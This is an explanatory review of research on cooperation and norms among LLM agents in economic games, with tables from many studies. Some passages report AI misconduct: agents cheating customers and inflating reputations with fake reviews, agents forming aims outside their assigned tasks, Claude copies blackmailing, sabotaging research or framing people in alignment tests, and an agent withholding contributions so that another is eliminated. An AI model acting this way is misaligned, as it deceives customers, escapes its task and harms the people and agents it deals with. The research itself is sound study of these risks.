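Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between staying honest and cheating once before starting again. In simplified form, an agent stays honest when

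gain from cheating < future income lost + cost of starting again + deposit forfeited

Suppose an agent with a good record earns 10 more a week than a newcomer and would need eight weeks to rebuild that record under a new name. If a new identity costs 5, cheating costs the agent 85 in total, so a customer can safely trust it with 60. If fake reviews shorten the rebuilding to two weeks, cheating costs only 25, and the agent does better by taking the 60. A deposit of 40 that the platform keeps after any fraud would raise the cost to 65, making honesty more profitable again.

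A better reputation does not always make an agent safer to deal with. It gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts larger jobs, where there is more to steal. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits also have a drawback, since they can make honest work more expensive and so affect how much effort an agent puts into it.

Fake reviews already appear to be common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry for AI agents on several blockchains. On Ethereum, 81% of the correctly registered agents that offered a service had reviews from suspected fake accounts. Among those that also had other reviews, removing the suspect ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. These figures depend on how accurately the researchers identified fake accounts, but customers who relied on the published scores would probably have trusted many agents too much.

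Törnberg recommends holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent and recording both what the agent does and which model it runs on. Operators could then no longer escape a bad record by renaming an agent. But this would also remove one of the attractions of an open registry, which is that strangers can join anonymously.

### Altruistic and selfish groups

Groups can also develop different norms under the same rules and records, sometimes without anyone planning it. In a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, for example, agents formed shared conventions and aims outside their assigned tasks.

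Gupta and colleagues set the starting norms in their simulated fishery by giving some agents an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups started out altruistic, selfish or mixed, and fished in either a harsh environment, where stocks regrew slowly, or a rich one, where stocks regrew three times as fast. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of model, starting group and environment. Each game lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

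In the harsh environment, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early however they started out. In the rich environment, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while Claude and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds from any starting point.

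The next table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor explained.

| Factor | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting beliefs | 2% (could be chance) | 2% |
| Particular combination of model and beliefs | 11% | 4% (could be chance) |

Starting beliefs alone explained little. In the harsh environment, the combination of model and beliefs explained more than their separate effects combined, while in the rich environment the model mattered most. The rest of the variation, 81% in the harsh environment and 66% in the rich one, was between games with the same model and starting beliefs.

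Norms may still matter even though beliefs had a small effect, because each agent's starting belief was only a sentence or so long and the group could vote for a different norm after the first round. DeepSeek-R1 revised its proposed fishing targets during the game, whereas GPT-4o hardly changed them. Survival also depends on judging how fast the fish stock regrows, so a group of generous agents can still fail.

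How norms spread also mattered. In a test with three of the models, groups that could see how well other members had done, but could not vote, lasted only about 18 rounds. Agents may have copied whoever had caught the most fish, which would spread overfishing. Groups that started out selfish lasted 38 rounds when they could vote but could not see which members were doing best, so an explicit agreement apparently overcame the selfish start.

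### Labels that split a group

Information irrelevant to the task can also divide a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed agents from up to five open-weight model families in groups of 9 to 25. In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, it had to agree repeatedly on which member to remove. All the agents succeeded or failed together, so none gained by favouring its own family. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others.

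When agents could see which family each member belonged to, they formed factions along family lines. On a scale where 0 means the factions matched the families no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 with family labels and from 0.02 to 0.08 without them.

To test whether agents were recognising the writing of models from their own family, the researchers gave every agent a false label. The agents mostly formed factions based on the false labels rather than their real families. Factions also formed when the labels were only colours, such as teal and coral. The models' writing styles and their developers' reputations therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

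Across the tasks, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) to reach a decision. They succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. One possible explanation is that agents with no other reason to prefer a candidate relied on the labels, the only difference they could see. But labels also divided groups that had to answer difficult science questions, and these groups gave about 10% fewer correct answers.

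These results show that more information about identity can be harmful, but not that labels make agents more selfish, because the tests used coordination problems rather than social dilemmas. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding model families from the agents while the operator keeps a record of them. A platform could still show each agent's track record, which reputation depends on, without naming its developer. The tests did not include the largest closed models or longer everyday tasks.

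### One model playing six societies

A prompt can give a model the norms of a whole society. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used web searches to write cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga, the Aché and the Hadza. They told ChatGPT 3.5 to answer as a typical member of each society and had it play the dictator and ultimatum games. The model answered yes or no for each possible split of a day's wage, and the researchers repeated every question 100 times.

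The answers differed between societies in roughly the same pattern as the field results. The Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more self-interested than the Aché agents, just as real Machiguenga and Tsimane proposers had offered less than Aché ones. None of the six was purely selfish. The Yanomami agents, for whom there were no field results to compare, were the closest to selfish as proposers but often refused low offers as responders.

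The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears. The profiles described how each society shares, so the model may have just followed the description. The web pages behind the profiles, or the model's training text, may also have included the original experiments. The Yanomami results avoid part of this problem, but nobody can check them until researchers play the games with Yanomami people.

Even so, the experiment shows that one set of weights can produce several patterns of sharing. González Bonorino and colleagues obtained comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though all three models are now old. Each profile was part of the prompt, so it moved with the agent. An owner could replace a Machiguenga profile with an Aché one in seconds, and customers would meet a more generous agent under the same name, even though the platform's rules had not changed.

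## Do AI models have a stable cooperative disposition?

A model that can play both a generous Aché villager and a more selfish Machiguenga one could still have a cooperative disposition of its own, as people do to some extent. The best evidence that models have one comes from an attempt to use their behaviour in games to predict how well they work in teams.

### Games that predict teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from twelve families. In each of six games, ten copies of the same model played in two groups of five. The model's average choices in the games made up its "cooperative profile".

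| Game | What each player decides | Choice that counts as cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | How much effort to make; everyone earns twice the lowest effort in either group, minus their own effort | More effort |
| Common pool | How much to take from a pool; whatever remains triples and all ten share it | Taking less |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, and then whether to pay to penalise members of their own group | Taking less |
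| Collective risk | How much to pay towards a target; if the players miss it, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings | Paying more |
| O-Ring | How much to withdraw from a pool to improve their own work; one worthless piece of work ruins the group's product | Withdrawing less |
| Public good | How much to keep and how much to give to their own group or to everyone | Giving more to the group |

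The common pool is a typical social dilemma. A player who takes one more unit raises their own payoff by 0.7 and lowers that of each of the other nine players by 0.3. Each player earns 30 if nobody takes anything, but 10 if everyone takes the maximum of 10 units.

The researchers then gave the same models a more realistic job. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, for example on how several species interact. All the teams shared one budget for the text they read and wrote, and if it ran out, the report stayed unfinished. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the correct findings. Another model scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. There were 17,388 runs in all.

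More capable models might do better in both the games and the science, so Kumar and colleagues adjusted for model size, for whether the model reasons at length before answering, and for scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. The table shows the associations that remained. Each figure is the change in a report's score, in percentage points, associated with a difference of one standard deviation (roughly a model's typical distance from the average).

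| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest link | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Larger payments in collective risk | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Larger withdrawals in O-Ring | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Taking more from the common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (could be chance) |
| Taking more from the common pool with sanctions | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
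| Larger gifts to the group in the public good | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable property of a model, separate from its general ability. The O-Ring result is the most consistent, because models that withdrew more wrote worse reports on all three measures. The games are also a quick test, since playing all six once took about 1.5 minutes, compared with more than ten for one run of the science task.

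The table supports the narrower conclusion that a model's play helps to predict its teamwork, but cooperative play doesn't consistently predict good teamwork. Of the 18 associations, nine favour the more cooperative models, eight favour the less cooperative ones and one could be due to chance. The two largest figures, +65.1 and −52.0, come from nearly identical games. Models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other. If so, no analysis can reliably separate the two effects.

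Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret as evidence of restraint. If both groups succeed, each player earns 20 minus the amount they withdrew, so withdrawing lowers their own payoff. Under the published rules, both groups fail if all ten players withdraw 5 units each, but succeed if they withdraw 6 each. Withdrawing up to 6 is therefore more like contributing than greed, and only larger withdrawals waste the shared pool.

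Kumar and colleagues describe their results as predictive, not causal. There is also less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because each model's profile is the same in every run. In effect, the analysis compares 41 models using six measures of play and five of ability. The equation has no term for other lasting differences between models, so the published margins of error are probably too small.

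The game results show little general willingness to make sacrifices. Models came close to the best outcome for everyone in 64% of weakest-link games, but in only 2.4% of public goods games and 0.5% of common pool games. Restraint in a common pool game requires giving something up, whereas high effort in a weakest-link game requires trust in the other players. A player who expects the others to work hard in that game does best by working equally hard.

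### The same game in different units

A disposition should also survive changes that make no difference to the choice. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this by multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, using ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation and were told to keep their penalties low. Before scaling, each player received a penalty of 2 in a round if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10.

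The factor should not matter to a selfish player or to a prosocial one. Suppose the factor is λ and the partner is going to cooperate. In a single round, cooperating instead of defecting costs the player 2λ and saves the partner 8λ. A player who gives weight w to the partner's penalties cooperates when

8λ × w > 2λ, which simplifies to w > 0.25

λ cancels out, so changing it should matter no more than listing a shop's prices in pence instead of pounds. But in 10,000 games, all five models in the main study behaved differently when λ changed.

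| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Factor | Highest cooperation rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.25 | 45% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 100 | 49% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 1,000 | 87% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 0.01 | 68% | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 0.01 | 91% | 2 |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models when the factor was 0.01 and the most cooperative when it was 2. Two benchmarks that each used one of these scales would have ranked it at opposite ends. The other models were steadier, and Gemini cooperated more than GPT, Claude and Qwen at every scale. Some differences between models are therefore stable, even though the models' levels of cooperation change with the scale.

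Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and cooperated at larger ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, besides weighing the penalties, it attached a fixed value to keeping faith with its partner. An agent like that should cooperate when little is at stake and defect when the penalties grow. The change also appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other's behaviour, so it did not come from how the games unfolded.

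Han and colleagues suggest several explanations but cannot choose between them. Most of the change came between the smallest factors and 1, and models may process decimals such as 0.02 differently from whole numbers. The story about the interrogation also stayed the same while the numbers changed, so it may have influenced the models more when the numbers were small.

### Told to be selfish

Each agent in this experiment also read one line about its character, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The next table shows how much more often the "cooperative" agents cooperated than the "selfish" ones, in percentage points. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more often.

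| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 (could be chance) |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen was the most extreme case, cooperating in 80% of rounds when instructed to be selfish and 7% when instructed to be cooperative. Han and colleagues think the likely reason is the story used in the game, because a suspect can cooperate either with a partner in crime or with the police. If Qwen and Grok took "cooperative" to mean helping the police, they were following the instruction, but the researchers scored their choices the opposite way. This would not explain why the instruction's effect on Claude and Gemini changed direction with the size of the penalties. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an older model that the researchers report separately, behaved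 as its instruction suggested at every penalty size.

Every agent was given one of the two lines describing its character, so the experiment does not show how the models behave without such a description. The overall rates average the two roles together, so Qwen's rate of about 44% does not represent either its selfish agents or its cooperative ones.

Han and colleagues also ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and calculated how much of the variation in average cooperation each factor explained.

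| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Payoff scale | 5.8% |
| Language of the prompt | 1.5% |
| Particular combination of model and payoff scale | 17.9% |
| Particular combination of model and language | 17.0% |
| Particular combination of language and payoff scale | 3.6% |
| Everything else | 8.7% |

The model alone explains almost half of the variation, which is the best evidence in this study for a disposition. But another 35% comes from differences in how models react to the payoff scale or the language, neither of which changes the dilemma. These shares depend on which models, scales and languages the researchers included, and without Grok the payoff scale alone explains only 0.9%. The table also doesn't show the effect of the line about character, because each average combines both versions.

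The effect of language is also uncertain because the prompts differed in wording. The Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. In English alone, Grok's cooperation ranged from 14% to 100%.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour too. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents cooperated less in four repeated dilemmas when they could recall more of the past. An owner who lengthens an agent's memory to make it more useful might therefore make it less cooperative without changing its weights.

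### Different models on the same network

If dispositions exist, different models should behave differently under identical rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models in a networked prisoner's dilemma that people had played in an earlier experiment. In each population, 625 agents running the same model were placed on a grid, each with about four neighbours. In each round, an agent chose either to cooperate with all its neighbours or to defect against all of them. It earned 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing if the neighbour defected. An agent with four cooperating neighbours could earn 28 by cooperating or 40 by defecting.

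The models settled at very different levels of cooperation. Qwen3 32B settled at the highest level, and Llama 4 came closest to the human level. Llama models that other developers had modified to stop them refusing requests also behaved differently from the originals. The payoffs and the network were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the models, although they may not extend to other games.

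Llama 4's cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, much as people's had, but its agents differed from one another much less than people did. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while Llama agents cooperated 29% of the time, with a standard deviation of 7. Llama agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made some aspects of their behaviour more human, but not their response to neighbours.

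A similar average can therefore come from a different way of deciding, which would matter once the neighbours changed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also gave the agents three personas and got consistent results with each. But personas had large effects in the interrogation game, so the influence of a prompt seems to depend on the game as well as the model.

### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

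In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate because of what cooperation achieves. Six players each start with 40 units. The game lasts ten rounds, and in each one a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. The group's target is a total of 120, and if the players reach it, they all keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

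A group that shares the cost equally pays 20 units each and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Paying is better for the group when

20 > 40 × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 0.5

At a risk of 10%, players who pay nothing keep 36 units on average, so reaching the target costs more than it saves. At a risk of zero, paying makes the payer poorer and protects nobody. In an earlier experiment with these rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

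Four of the five AI models paid about the same at every level of risk above zero. The fifth, Grok, overpaid throughout. The researchers also tried a neutral wording, which dropped phrases such as the statement that the group "must" reach the target. A second version of the neutral wording added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average number of units each player paid in groups where every player was the same model.

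| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

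Only GPT paid nothing from the start when there was no risk. Once the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini stopped paying at zero risk but still paid their full share at 10% risk. This could be caution, since a player who strongly dislikes losing everything might pay 20 units to remove even a small risk. Only GPT went from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

When asked in separate calls whether paying the equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. Their payments in the game, however, hardly changed.

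The models did respond to other players. Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted players, who either never paid or always paid the maximum. Claude, Gemini and GPT nearly stopped paying once the target was out of reach or already met. Qwen paid another 12 units on average after the target was out of reach, and Grok paid another 16 after the group had met it. The prompt did not show the total in the pool, so some of this waste may have come from arithmetic errors.

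### Is it good to cooperate regardless?

An agent that contributes its share every time, without weighing the odds, makes it easier for its partners to plan. Gemini contributed exactly 2 units in every round in almost all of its games, and groups of only Gemini agents always reached the target. Qwen also usually contributed 2 units a round, but then contributed nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Everyone in these mixed groups would have been better off if Qwen had contributed as rigidly as Gemini.

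Habitual cooperators can also compete successfully with less generous agents. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copied whichever model earned more. With 30 agents, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. With six agents, all in the same group, the model that paid least did best, because an agent that pays less than the others in its group always ends up with more than they do.

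But habit also reduces what players earn. Averaged over all levels of risk, the best a player could expect was 25.5 units. Gemini players earned 20 and Grok players only 5. Both models reached the target every time, so the success rate alone would not show this difference.

Ignoring conditions when deciding whether to cooperate is a virtue only for some conditions. People admire someone who behaves well even when nobody is watching or when cheating would benefit them, but they do not usually admire someone who pays for protection against a disaster that cannot happen. Under the earlier inequality, a payment at zero risk gives the other players nothing, so even an agent that valued their income as highly as its own would have no reason to make it. Such payments are therefore not evidence of concern for others.

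Paying at zero risk is not always a sign of inattention. Claude and Gemini stopped as soon as the prompt told them what mattered, so they were able to notice that paying was pointless. Before that, they may have treated the target as their task, which would be reasonable when the prompt named a target and no other goal. Inattention better explains the behaviour of Grok, which kept paying under every wording and after the target was met. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also found slow adjustment in language models, which took longer than people to adapt when a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma switched strategy halfway through.

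### Can training create a disposition that travels?

Developers can also try to train a disposition into a model, but it may not appear in situations unlike the training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests of serious misconduct instead of economic games. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then placed each copy in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged across the three tests.

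| Additional training | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of these examples | about 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the AI advises users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice set without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

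The advice examples are the most relevant to disposition. In training, the model only talked to people who faced a hard choice, but in the tests it faced the choice itself and could act on it. The training still carried over, using about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

Training on cases that resembled the test was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a model trained on the token game could cooperate when tested on that game but cooperate less in unfamiliar situations.

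Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents persisted through later training by trial and error, which matters because developers usually keep training a model for other purposes.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalised well and others did not, and they tested older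 models and a few kinds of misconduct.

Part of the difficulty is that models can learn different values from the same examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still generalise to different values. Examples in which an agent always contributes its share could likewise teach one model to help others and another to meet whatever target the prompt names. Their behaviour would differ only in a case such as the disaster with no risk.

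More encouragingly, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, these problems already have established tests, whereas the economic games still give conflicting results about which models are cooperative.

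Skills learned by training on a game can carry over to new partners. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had models negotiate with copies of themselves and trained them on the more successful negotiations. They trained models separately on cooperative, competitive and intermediate versions of the game. The models' scores rose 14- to 17-fold against copies, and with people they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as untrained models. This is only weak evidence about disposition, because the models played the same game with people as with copies, and a model can learn to win points in a cooperative game without becoming more cooperative elsewhere.

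A stricter test would train a model in one dilemma and examine it in others. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar design, but with prompts instead of training. After agents played simpler games, another model wrote lessons for them to read before a public goods game with punishment. A control group played only the final game. To test for a disposition in the weights, researchers could train one copy of a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and compare it with an untrained copy in the common pool and collective-risk games. If the trained copy has learned to care about other players, it should take less from the common pool than the untrained copy. In the collective-risk game, it should contribute more when the risk is high, but nothing when there is no risk.

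## How can one tell whether the model, the rule or the pairing is responsible?

To separate the effects of the model from those of the rules, researchers need a crossed design, an experiment that runs every model under every regime. Testing one trained model in several dilemmas would show where it cooperates, but the rules of those dilemmas could still be the cause of its cooperation. The smallest crossed design has two models and two regimes, as in this table of invented cooperation rates.

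| Invented rates | No fine | Large fine | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Regime's average | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The model effect is 20 percentage points, which is how much more A cooperates than B on average across the two regimes. The rule effect is 40 points, which is how much the fine raises cooperation on average across the two models. But the fine adds 20 points to A's rate and 60 to B's. The 40-point difference between these gains is the interaction, which measures how much the pairing matters. It would be zero if the fine had raised both models' rates equally.

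The interaction can't be measured without all four results. B reaches 80% with the fine, but a researcher who hadn't tested that pairing would naturally guess 40%, assuming that B would gain 20 points as A did.

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) changed the rules and the agents' information one at a time in a simulated mining settlement, where software checked every attempted act against the true state of the world. With the agents held fixed, adding one rule about evidence cut false accusations of sabotage from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. With the software held fixed, the researchers gave the agents false information. Those that trusted it made 5,455 futile attempts, and the software refused them all. Some kinds of good behaviour can therefore come from the institution whatever the agents believe. The researchers note that the design was not crossed and that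 no agent was looking for a way round the checks.

### The share due to the model

Researchers often go a step further and report what share of the variation each factor explains. In a two-by-two table, each result equals the overall average, plus or minus half the model effect, half the rule effect and a quarter of the interaction. For model A without the fine, that is

60 + 10 − 20 + 10 = 60

Each term's share of the variation is its square divided by the sum of the three squares. Here the terms are 10, 20 and 10, and their squares are 100, 400 and 100, so the model accounts for 17% of the variation, the rule for 67% and the pairing for 17%.

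Now suppose the experimenter had tried a small fine instead, under which A cooperates 70% of the time and B 30%.

| Regimes compared | Model effect | Rule effect | Interaction | Share due to model | Share due to rule | Share due to pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine and large fine | 20 points | 40 points | 40 points | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| No fine and small fine | 40 points | 10 points | 0 points | 94% | 6% | 0% |

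The model's share rises from 17% to 94%, although neither model has changed. The first experimenter would report that cooperation depends mainly on the rules, and the second that it depends almost entirely on the model.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about heredity and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences explain. Lewontin argued that a highly heritable trait is not necessarily hard to change. Even if its heritability is 100%, a simple change of environment could alter it completely. Treatments for inherited disorders of metabolism depend on this possibility.

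Lewontin compared two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the credit by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. We can still calculate shares of variation, but Lewontin called this a "local analysis" because the shares describe only the particular mix of genes and environments in the sample.

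He thought scientists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of how each genotype turns out in each environment. For example, he plotted how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the chromosome that did best at one temperature did worse at another. For AI agents, the equivalent is the full table of cooperation rates, which researchers should publish alongside any shares they calculate from it.

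In games too, which model cooperates more can depend on the rule. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cooperation of players who kept the same partner with that of players whose partners changed.

| Players | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |

People cooperated less when their partners changed, while Phi cooperated more. If we compare only people and Phi, the interaction between player and rule explains 97% of the variation, so the averages alone could wrongly suggest that neither matters. If we compare Phi with Qwen, the choice of model explains 94%.

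Shares have a more general meaning when every rule affects every model equally, because the gap between two models is then the same under any rule. Researchers sometimes assume this without testing it. For instance, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) includes separate terms for the model and the form of governance in its main analysis, but no term for their combination. That analysis can estimate a rule's average effect, but not whether the rule works for one model and fails for another.

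Someone choosing an agent must also decide how much weight to give each regime. *Diversity and its causes* raises this question about Lewontin's environments, which a researcher could weight equally or by how common they are. In the invented table with the large fine, A is 20 points ahead of B when the regimes are weighted equally. If the agent will spend 90% of its time in markets without a fine, the expected rates are 62% for A and 26% for B, a gap of 36 points.

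### Why studies disagree about what matters most

In some studies the model matters more than the rules because the rules hardly differ. Han and colleagues varied the units of the payoffs and the language of the prompt, neither of which changes the dilemma. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also finds that the choice of model mattered more than the type of game or prompt. Its two games were versions of one game, in which a player can take 75% of a shared sum and end the game or pass the turn to the other player. A small rule effect in such a study may mean that rules have little effect on the models, or only that the experimenter did not change the rules much.

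*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in a study of training. The researchers trained 49 small models on each of 15 games and measured how much this improved their play in the other 14. The pair of games explained 77.1% of the variation in improvement, the model 2.8%, and the combination of model and pair the remaining 20.1%. But the researchers scored each model against its own earlier performance, which removes many of the differences between models before the calculation starts. Also, the target was the play that game theory recommends, which in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The two studies therefore measured different things, and this result does not contradict that of Han and colleagues.

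The choice of models can also affect the results. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measures how well 12 models play 50 strategic games. The interaction between model and game was about a third as large as the model effect, but about two thirds as large without Llama 3.3 70B. Both estimates are imprecise. In the agent benchmarks that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses, however, removing any one model made little difference to the shares. Researchers can easily check this by removing each model in turn, and should do the same with each regime.

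### Five rules for sharing a failure

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports the largest crossed experiment on this question. Red-teaming normally means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Chen applies it to rules by keeping the agents, their goal and their task the same and changing only the sentence of the prompt that states the rule.

Three copies of a model share 12 units of resources, divided equally or unequally. They have up to three rounds to pay a target amount into a common fund, and the game ends as soon as they reach it. The prompt tells each agent to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, the game eliminates everyone who remains. What happens after an earlier failed round depends on the rule:

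- **All or nothing:** nobody is eliminated before the end.
- **Random:** the game eliminates one agent by lot.
- **Vote:** the agents choose whom to eliminate.
- **Poorest:** the game eliminates the agent with the least left.
- **Richest:** the game eliminates the agent with the most left.

Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents have 11 between them, so everyone can survive. But under the "poorest" rule, they can contribute nothing in the first round, wait until the poorest agent is eliminated, and contribute the 10 units later. They lose nothing by waiting, and they no longer have to share the outcome with a third survivor. In a similar game, one agent wrote, "By contributing 0 this round, I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant".

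The 12 units can be divided in 19 ways, and there are 12 possible targets, which makes 228 contexts. Chen ran seven models in every context under all five rules, 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated, which Chen calls fatality.

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
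| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing only the rule changed fatality by between 22 percentage points (GPT-4.1 nano) and 58 (Claude Haiku 4.5), depending on the model. The "richest" rule was the safest of the five for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four other models. GPT-5.1 was least safe under the vote, and the two Gemini models were least safe under the "poorest" rule.

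Chen concludes that there is no safe default, which is strictly true, although the all-or-nothing rule was the safest for six of the seven models and five of them lost almost nobody under it. A group that fails under this rule loses all its members, and this happened to Gemini 3 Pro groups in about 41% of games. An operator who chose the rule for its good average and then switched to Gemini 3 Pro would have made a serious mistake.

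The models' written reasoning helps explain why the same rule had different effects. Under the vote, GPT-5.1 agents kept their resources to bargain with, and first-round contributions came to only 5% of the target. Under the "richest" rule, GPT-4.1 mini agents often tried to avoid being the richest instead of reaching the target. Eliminating the richest agent also destroyed resources that the group needed. The survivors could still cover the shortfall in only 33% of these games, compared with 96% under the "poorest" rule.

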